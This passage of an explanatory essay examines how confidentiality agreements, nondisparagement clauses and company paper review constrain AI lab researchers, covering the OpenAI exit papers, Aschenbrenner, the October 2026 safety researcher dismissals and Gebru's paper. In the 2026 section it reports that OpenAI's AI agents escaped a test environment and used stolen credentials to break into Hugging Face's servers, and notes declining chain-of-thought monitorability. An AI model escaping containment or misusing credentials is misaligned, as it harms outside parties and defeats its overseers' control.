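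English judges have more room to weigh the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1985), two former employees of a company that made police breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal papers that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal accepted that the papers were confidential but allowed the newspaper to publish, because drivers could be wrongly convicted. A monitoring failure at Google DeepMind in London might support a similar argument, at least if the danger to the public were serious and press publication were a reasonable way to expose it.

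The California researcher might try to reduce her risk by writing only "Last week's tests frightened me." This leaves out the number and any mention of an unreleased model, but it still reveals that the lab ran tests last week and that an informed person disliked the results. A court might find no breach, or a small one with no measurable harm. But under at-will employment, the lab can dismiss her without proving a breach. "I am more worried than I was a month ago" would be even safer, but of almost no use to readers.

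She could instead remove the model's name and all figures from the internal test report and send the rest to an outside expert. The result might contain no trade secrets and still be confidential, since the lab's definition of confidential information may cover all work product. Redaction also depends on guessing what someone else would find informative. An author tends to delete obvious things, like code and numbers, and leave in a date or planning assumption that seems unimportant. A new note based on public research is usually safer than an edited internal document, if it can make the same point.

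Finally, suppose a newspaper had already printed the result. A trade secret stops being one when it becomes generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for unscrambling DVDs, because copies were already all over the internet. The court added that a brief or obscure posting wouldn't necessarily destroy a secret. Confidentiality agreements often exempt public information too, but many of those exemptions don't cover information that became public through someone's breach.

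Repeating the newspaper's figure of 14 out of 50 would add nothing to the article, but if she said the figure was right, she would be telling readers that the rumour was true. Also, when a leak appears in the press, a company will look for its source among the people who have been talking about the subject.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's planning document

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The dispute was about a redacted document of the kind just described. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautions that the details are "at least according to Leopold".

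Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI and shared it with three outside researchers for comments, which he said staff did all the time. Before sending it, he had checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the version he sent, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this absurd, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year deadline in July 2023 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked freely about such timelines.

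He also believed the document wasn't the main reason he was fired. The previous year he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate against foreign spies, and after a security incident he had sent it to members of the board. He received a formal warning for sending it. He said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him over the document instead of giving him another warning.

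An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised while at the company did not lead to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security. The document is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the disputed line read in context.

A small change in wording would matter a good deal. "I expect AGI by 2027 or 2028" is a forecast that many people outside OpenAI had also made. "We are planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028" is a fact about the company's plans, which competitors and investors might want to know even if the dates themselves are widely discussed. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI had a technical case that the line was confidential, but sharing it did little harm. That would make his claim about the security memo more plausible, but would not prove it.

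### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI later cited a "breach of trust" by the three. All of them had worked closely with people outside the company, much of it on a break-in by OpenAI's own models.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, got six days of access, and that critics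 thought METR had too little time and access to investigate properly. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also took part in the investigation.

The other subject was "monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or other models can monitor it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Before joining OpenAI, the three had helped start a position paper by researchers from several companies, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity for safety. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why monitorability had fallen in the Astra family of models. Balesni was trying to get competing labs to agree on commitments to preserve it. Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough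 to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made popular.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and their posts on X describe three rather different situations.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". In his account of the meeting, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he also says that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies during it, and that he made every effort to follow them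 as they stood at the time.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to METR, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

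In the letter, Balesni explains his talks with other companies. He says he coordinated them with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. On X he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The post gives his view of the company's motive but doesn't identify a rule that OpenAI accused him of breaking.

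OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an October 9 statement in which the company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations to Forlini, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

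Later reports added a more specific suspicion. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the suspected leak involved model designs. The setting is weak evidence of what anyone sent, because people use it both to hide things and as an ordinary precaution. Using it could still break a rule on keeping records of work conversations, if OpenAI had one that applied.

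The two sides agree on little beyond the facts that OpenAI dismissed the three, citing their handling of information, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. They mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the three say that conduct that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal the next month. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general ban on sharing internal material without making clear how much a person assigned to an outside investigation may share.

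They also disagree about whether anything confidential left the company. According to Constantin, the three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, yet Balesni says he shared documents after removing the sensitive parts. These statements are consistent if "confidential" means sensitive, but under a definition as broad as xAI's, the redacted documents could still be confidential. Contracts of that kind normally allow disclosures that the job requires or an officer has approved, so Balesni's best argument may be that his superiors knew what he was doing. Korbak's may be that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. Wang's case is different because, by her account, the problem was access to information inside the company rather than disclosure.

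OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the researchers shared, who received it or which policy each of them broke. Press descriptions of the material differ. According to Nolan, Bloomberg's reporting concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, not the design of its models. There were also rumours inside the company. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a less monitorable design, and point out that the article damaged their negotiations with other labs. They had also heard talk of a board-level memo being shared, but say that nobody at OpenAI asked them about it.

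They asked OpenAI to write rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, to keep frontier models monitorable, and to honour Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They feared that the dismissals would become an excuse to limit METR's work. They did not threaten to sue in the letter. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thought that California's whistleblower law probably would not, and probably should not, cover disclosures to a private safety organisation. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire them.

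On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin notes that they also wanted a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened its own investigation, but Nolan describes those inquiries as being about cybersecurity and safety practices, not the three researchers.

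Some of this would be fairly easy to settle. The policies in force during the METR investigation would show how clear the rules were, and the IT department's records would show whether Wang had asked it to remove her access. OpenAI could probably release both without revealing anything about how its models work. But any Signal messages that disappeared may be impossible to recover.

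## Promises not to criticise the company

A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements based entirely on public information, so a researcher can break it without revealing any internal facts. Sentence (b) of the Saturday post, "My employer is being reckless", is the sort of remark these clauses target.

Confidentiality agreements and defamation law restrict a researcher less than a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally cover published material, and defamation law doesn't cover true statements or opinions that imply no false facts. The table shows how all three apply to things a former researcher might say.

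| Statement | Breach of confidentiality? | Defamation? | Breach of a broad nondisparagement clause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The lab's published safety plan is too weak." | No, the plan is public | No, it is an opinion | Yes |
| "Monitoring failed in 14 unpublished tests out of 50" (true) | Yes | No | Probably |
| "The lab invented its test results" (false, and she knows it) | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
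| "The lab's next model comes out in March" (true but unannounced) | Yes | No | No |

If the researcher who wrote the Saturday post still works at the lab, she has probably not promised not to criticise it, because companies usually ask for that promise when someone leaves. The lab could sue her for defamation over sentence (b), but dismissing her would be easier. It would struggle to win the lawsuit because "reckless" is closer to a judgement than to a fact that a court could test.

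A researcher who resigns and turns down the separation agreement can call the lab reckless as often as she likes if she keeps its secrets, because the lab can no longer fire her and she hasn't promised not to criticise it. If she signed the agreement, calling the lab reckless would probably breach it, even if the claim was true or she relied only on the lab's own press releases. The lab could seek compensation and a court order to stop her. Whether it would win depends largely on the agreement's wording and how the lab got her signature.

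### OpenAI's exit papers

The best-documented example comes from OpenAI, whose exit papers became public in May 2024. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* on May 17 that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing all their vested equity. Five days later, Vox published her second article, along with key documents showing how the company pressured them.

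OpenAI gave its staff "units", which carried a share of its profits, instead of ordinary stock. Under the incorporation documents of the company that handled these units, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A termination letter repeated that people with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units.

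A general release normally means giving up the right to sue over things that happened during the job. OpenAI's release also restricted what employees could say about the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that Adam Scholl co-wrote on the forum LessWrong later that month, quotes the main clauses. The employee could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the promise would owe "all damages OpenAI might incur".

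The condition about harming OpenAI's reputation made the clause somewhat narrower than a ban on all criticism. Dry technical criticism in a review might have fallen outside it. But the clause made no exception for true statements or public facts, and a person facing unlimited damages wouldn't want to risk a remark that might breach it.

Another clause barred staff from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors, among others. According to the post, this banned almost anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which could include helping to regulate it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. His interpretation fits the wording better, but the promise not to disparage OpenAI was restrictive even without this clause.

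The employee also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". A person who signed therefore couldn't explain their silence, and outsiders could easily take it to mean that the person had no complaints.

In two cases that Vox examined, the termination papers expired after seven days, although the equity documents allowed 60. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that they had to sign the release within seven days. Another person asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "doing things by the book".

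One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his units but lost the main way to sell them. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in these sales. They also let the company reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

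### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, left in April 2024 without signing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets later put the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. His confidentiality agreement still applied, so he was risking the money only for the right to state opinions and discuss public facts.

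He confirmed the refusal in a LessWrong comment on May 11, and Piper's first article appeared six days later. She has since said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. A spokeswoman told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI thought this was a change of policy. When asked if it was, the company replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

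On May 18, Altman posted that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then found his signature, dated April 10, 2023, on the incorporation documents that contained it. The signature means that he had every opportunity to know about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he had read it, because chief executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted internally that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the article.

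According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a 2025 court declaration, filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his claim with some caution.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the clause from its exit papers and released most past employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. If the message applied to Kokotajlo too, refusing to sign cost him far less than he had expected.

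The message included no promise of access to tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. The spokesperson didn't address people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company.

### The effort to find out who was still bound

Some internet companies publish a "warrant canary", a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If such a demand arrives, they take the statement down, and customers can infer what happened. Scholl's post proposed something similar for OpenAI. Former employees who were free to criticise the company would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

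The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported being released. It raised particular concerns about people who now worked on AI policy or tested models for safety. Among those it listed were Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, but it did not establish that either had signed.

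Hilton thought the post exaggerated how much the clause would matter in such jobs, since officials usually avoid criticising individual companies anyway. Other commenters answered that the secrecy was the bigger problem. A government can ask an official to sell shares in a company, but it can't manage a conflict of interest that the official has promised to hide. These commenters had the better argument about disclosure, but nobody gave an example of an official who softened a particular judgement because of the clause.

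The silence of former staff turned out to be poor evidence that they were still bound by a promise not to disparage the company. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email releasing them from that promise but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they asked for permission before telling anyone. Others did not want to attach their names to a controversy.

Piper, replying under the post, was confident that the release was nearly universal. About half a dozen former employees she had already interviewed told her they had since been released, many others confirmed the same, and nobody told her they had been left out. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get an email, but could be released if they asked. She thought the remaining exceptions were people with mutual clauses, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the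 leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Her sources were willing to speak to a journalist, so they may not have been typical, but her account is much better evidence than the small number of public announcements.

In some emails, OpenAI said it was "releasing" people from the clause, while in others it said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The second wording sounds easier to take back. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, noted that her original agreement could be changed only by a document both sides signed. A company would still have difficulty going back on such an email, because courts can hold a party to a promise that someone else has reasonably relied on.

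### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the government might pay for a tip. Such terms could violate an SEC rule against impeding reports to the agency.

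Whistleblower Network News reported that five senators led by Brian Schatz had asked Altman about the employee agreements. In a separate letter on August 1, Grassley (2024) requested the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. He asked for answers within two weeks.

AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed any direct SEC action in response to the complaint. The SEC told Business Insider that it won't confirm or deny that such submissions exist, so its silence doesn't mean it rejected the complaint (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024).

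### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic had used secret nondisparagement agreements too, though with much less pressure. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, left the company in mid-2022 after six months and published the text of his clause two years later. Each side agreed not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party". Under that wording, a disparaging remark could breach the agreement even if it was true.

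The agreement had exceptions for whistleblowing protected by British law, for reporting crimes to the police and for telling regulators about breaches of their rules. It also required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda received a cash payment. He had no Anthropic equity to lose, and he wrote that he could have left without signing, though he hadn't seriously considered it at the time.

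Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. Nanda thought this was unusually generous. This is less unusual in Britain, because employees there generally can't sign away their statutory employment claims without independent advice, and employers often contribute to the cost. But his agreement called him a consultant, so Anthropic may not have had to arrange any advice.

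These agreements became public in mid-2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He also said that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the promise against anyone raising safety concerns.

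McCandlish described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but Nanda said his was clear. The promise about enforcement also left some doubt, since it covered safety concerns but not, for example, complaints about how Anthropic treats its staff. Nanda asked for a complete release and got one. He first used it to say that he broadly liked Anthropic but worried that it was speeding up the race to build more capable models.

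There is less evidence about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies on whether they say that nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements can't prevent safety whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition, which AIWI summarises, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means that the company had published no such protection, which doesn't show that it uses these agreements.

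In a comment under Scholl's post, a former OpenAI employee who had later signed a contract with Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote that he had never been under a nondisparagement agreement with anyone. He had only made a time-limited promise to Alphabet about solicitation, which usually means not recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients. His contract can't establish what Google asks of everyone else.

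### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has shown how fast a company can enforce such a promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on global policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a separation agreement with a nondisparagement clause. In March 2025, she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses senior executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta called the book's claims either old or false. The book is not mainly about AI risk.

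Meta asked an arbitrator for an emergency order. On March 12, the day after publication, he found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim. He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, to do what she could to stop its further publication, and to make no more disparaging remarks. He didn't need to decide whether anything in the book was untrue, and didn't, because true statements can also breach a nondisparagement clause.

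The order didn't bind her publisher, Macmillan, which had never promised Facebook anything. Macmillan kept selling the book, which became a bestseller. Wynn-Williams couldn't promote it, but she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, partly about Meta's AI work and China. That September, the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta responded that she had agreed to the terms voluntarily and hadn't had to pay anything so far.

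An AI researcher who has signed a similar clause could face an order on the same timetable. An emergency arbitrator decides within days whether the company is likely to win, but a full hearing on whether the contract is valid comes much later. By then, the vote or product launch that the researcher wanted to speak about may be over.

### Whether OpenAI's promise was binding

OpenAI withdrew its clause before any court ruled on it. Several lawyers thought the clause was weak, for different reasons, some of which would help someone who refused to sign more than someone who had already signed.

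The most technical objection is that OpenAI gave nothing in return. A contract requires something of value from each side, which lawyers call consideration. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer who writes as Vilfredo's Ghost accepts that an employer can impose new terms on at-will staff in exchange for keeping them on. But letting employees keep vested units isn't a new benefit, because they already have a right to those units. Vox's documents support this argument, since the only consideration they mention is equity that had already vested.

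OpenAI could reply that its staff accepted the units on condition that they sign a release when they left. Keeping the units would then be a real benefit of signing, because anyone who refused would lose them. This is a reasonable answer for an ordinary release of legal claims, but a weaker one for a lifetime ban on criticism, which the earlier documents apparently didn't mention.

Vilfredo's Ghost, who had not seen the contracts and wasn't licensed in California, also pointed out that OpenAI could fix the problem by adding some new benefit. Even a small one would be enough, because courts don't usually ask whether an exchange was fair. OpenAI could simply promise not to disparage the employee. The mutual clauses that OpenAI kept in May 2024 are therefore the most likely to survive this objection. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic included both cash and a mutual promise, so it would have survived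 easily.

A separate objection is that OpenAI's papers contained terms staff didn't expect. Staff had agreed to sign a "general release", which most people would understand as a promise not to sue. If the employment contract didn't define the phrase more broadly, a departing employee could offer to sign an ordinary release and insist on keeping the units. That is a strong argument for someone in Kokotajlo's position. Someone who had read and signed the full release would find it harder to claim surprise at its terms, and Vilfredo's Ghost feared that people in this group "might be screwed". Barnes, who had signed, was more optimistic. Her legal advice was that the whole agreement probably wasn't enforceable.

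People who signed could argue economic duress, meaning that the other side used a wrongful threat to leave them no reasonable alternative. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer owed an excavation company about $72,000 but offered $50,000 if the company gave up its claim to the rest. The company was facing ruin and signed the release under protest, and a California appeals court refused to enforce it.

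Like the developer, OpenAI threatened to withhold something people had already earned if they didn't sign. It also set a seven-day deadline and resisted requests for more time, which strengthens the comparison. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

But the excavation company needed the money to survive, whereas an engineer with a new job at another lab might not. OpenAI could also argue that Kokotajlo's refusal proved people had a choice. A person who claims duress is also supposed to act promptly, so someone who signed in 2020, sold units in 2022 and objected in 2024 would have a weaker case. As Nanda describes it, his experience at Anthropic wouldn't count as duress.

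Public policy is the objection that bears most directly on AI risk. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that would seriously harm the public, even if both sides agreed to it freely. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American law gives great weight to freedom of contract, but that courts sometimes decline to enforce nondisclosure agreements against legitimate whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, see "some chance" that a company would lose such a case. They add that OpenAI's apology did not change the law, so another lab could still offer similar agreements.

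The law professor David Hoffman and Erik Lampmann go further in *Hushing Contracts* (2019), which is about sexual misconduct. They argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce agreements that hide serious wrongdoing, because the secrecy harms people who had no part in the bargain. Their reasoning could extend to an AI lab that pays someone to keep quiet about a danger to the public. It applies better to specific warnings than to sentence (b), because a reader who learns only that someone considers a lab reckless can do little to avoid the danger.

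California's ban on restraining people from their trade, which let Alleshouse keep the surfing inventions, might also protect a former employee who now evaluates AI models for a living. An evaluator who can't publish a critical report on OpenAI can't do the whole job. A commenter under Scholl's post suggested a similar argument, but it wouldn't help someone whose criticism isn't part of their trade, such as a retired engineer with a blog.

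### Limits in California and federal law

California restricts nondisparagement clauses. Under section 12964.5 of its Government Code, as in force since 2022, a separation agreement may not stop a former employee from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. An agreement with a nondisparagement clause must say that the person can still discuss harassment, discrimination or any other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell them that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so.

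OpenAI's seven-day deadline probably met the minimum of five business days, since seven days normally include five business days. But its representatives' reluctance to allow more time for legal advice was not really in the spirit of the law. Federal law gives employees aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a release that covers age discrimination claims.

The California law also has a large gap for critics of AI labs. Section 12964.5 protects statements about conduct that the speaker has reason to believe is unlawful, and much of what worries these critics is legal. It would cover a researcher who had reason to believe that her former lab had lied to investors and said so, but not one who said that the lab was lawfully building something too dangerous. As the state passes more laws on AI safety, more of the conduct that worries researchers may become unlawful, and statements about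 it would then be covered.

Another California law, designed to stop companies from using lawsuits to silence critics, may not help much either. It lets a defendant ask a judge early on to dismiss a weak case over speech on a public issue. But in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the state's Supreme Court noted that a person who has validly promised not to speak has in effect given up this protection. A researcher would therefore still have to argue about whether the promise was valid, probably before an arbitrator if the dispute was with OpenAI.

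The leading federal labour law case on promises not to criticise an employer involved McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that permanently laid off 11 unionised workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital offered them severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or disclosing the terms. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, even if the worker never signed, because it tended to discourage workers from exercising their right to act together over pay and conditions.

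The ruling has lost some of its force since then. In September 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital but didn't endorse the Board's decision to overturn two 2020 rulings that were friendlier to employers. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew his predecessor's memo interpreting the ruling broadly. The memo only guided the Board's own lawyers, so the ruling still stands. But the Board can reverse itself when its membership changes, as it did in 2023, so it would be risky for a researcher to rely on the case alone.

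Many safety researchers would have trouble using it anyway. The law excludes supervisors, which could include someone who leads a research team with real authority over its members. It also protects only speech connected with working conditions. During the OpenAI controversy, Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who has challenged similar clauses, said that rules against speaking about working conditions are illegal under federal law, but rules unrelated to working conditions are not. The law would probably protect a post saying "Managers punish people on the safety team who object to a launch", but probably not one saying "AI could kill everyone". "My employer is being reckless" might be protected, depending on what the rest of the post was about.

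### What kept former staff quiet

Even a clause that a court would reject can keep people quiet, because someone has to pay a lawyer to challenge it. LawAI makes this point about nondisclosure agreements generally. OpenAI also had reasons not to sue. Hilton thought enforcing the agreement would have looked extremely bad for the company, and that the agreement's main effect therefore depended on how restricted people felt. He suspected that some of them had never noticed the clause when they signed.

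Barnes described her own experience in the comments on Scholl's post. She didn't recall worrying about financial penalties, and she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism. To the extent the agreement affected her, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She thought confidentiality did more than the agreement to discourage criticism of the labs, because most of what an insider would want to criticise is something they saw at work. She thought the same of informal retaliation, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues, and of many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

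This is one person's account, and she had already sold her OpenAI equity when she wrote it. The threat to the money may have mattered much more to someone whose savings were mostly in unsold units.

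## Company review of research papers before publication

Researchers at a lab generally need the company's approval before submitting papers they write as part of their job to a conference or posting them online. This review lets the lab control what its current researchers publish about their work, so it rarely needs a nondisparagement clause for that purpose.

The company can insist on reviewing papers because it owns the copyright in what researchers write for work, the results are usually confidential until it releases them, and it can dismiss anyone who publishes without permission. A professor can normally submit a paper to a journal even if the university dislikes it, but a lab researcher who can't persuade the company's reviewers has to change the paper or drop it. Resigning doesn't give the researcher the right to publish the results.

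### How a paper gets approved

Labs publish little about their review procedures. Google's are the best documented, because staff emails and internal web pages reached the press in December 2020. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email in which Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that every paper they submit outside the company goes through review. Google required two weeks' notice. A "cross functional team" of people from several departments assessed the paper, and the company could ask for changes or find it unsuitable for submission.

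Google's standard review of research papers looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), carried by Insurance Journal. In June 2020, according to three employees, the company added a "sensitive topics" review, which told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Consulting them this early can end a project before a paper is written. Google explained on an internal page that even "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

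A lab has good reasons for some of these checks. A paper on training methods may reveal to competitors a technique that cost millions of dollars to find, and a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring may help people evade it too. Lawyers worry because US courts can admit what an employee writes about their own work as evidence against the employer. If an employee writes in a paper that a product probably infringes copyright, a plaintiff will quote it. Reputation is a weaker reason for changing a scientific paper, because a correct result can still embarrass a company.

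Suppose the researcher who wrote the Saturday post had instead written up her test result as a paper and submitted it for company review. The lab could refuse to let her publish it or make her wait six months. It could ask her to change "current monitoring is inadequate" to "monitoring has room to improve". Or it could let her publish the paper without the lab's name on it.

| Decision | What outsiders get | How they might find out |
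| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse publication | Nothing | Someone leaks it or complains on leaving |
| Delay publication | Everything, but later | The paper gives the dates of the experiments |
| Require edits to conclusions | The numbers, with a milder account of what they mean | Someone shows them an earlier draft |
| Remove names or affiliation | The full argument, but no sign that insiders stand behind it | An outside co-author mentions it |

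A delay can do nearly as much damage as a refusal. If the lab releases the model two months into a six-month embargo and replaces it two months after the embargo ends, the researcher's warning is held back for most of the time it could have helped anyone. Edits are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because good scientific reviewers also tell authors to tone down claims their data don't support.

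### Timnit Gebru's paper and the "positive tone"

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she wrote a paper with four Google colleagues and some outside academics on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chatbots. Its topics included the environmental impact of training these models and the biases they pick up from text. Gebru and her co-authors had already submitted the paper to a conference when Google told them to withdraw it.

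In an email to an internal list for women at Google and their allies, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. She said those teams did nothing for two months except ask her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by November 27. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she couldn't learn who had written it. She sent a detailed response, which she said Google ignored.

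Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said that it ignored research on making large models more efficient and reducing their biases, and that Google had approved dozens of papers by the same people. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers called her email to the list "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and ended her employment immediately.

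These accounts are partly compatible. Gebru could have told the policy team about the paper months ahead and still missed the formal deadline. She could also have threatened to leave at a later date and then lost her job immediately over the email. MIT Technology Review (2020) described her exit as the culmination of the conflict over the paper, which fits both versions.

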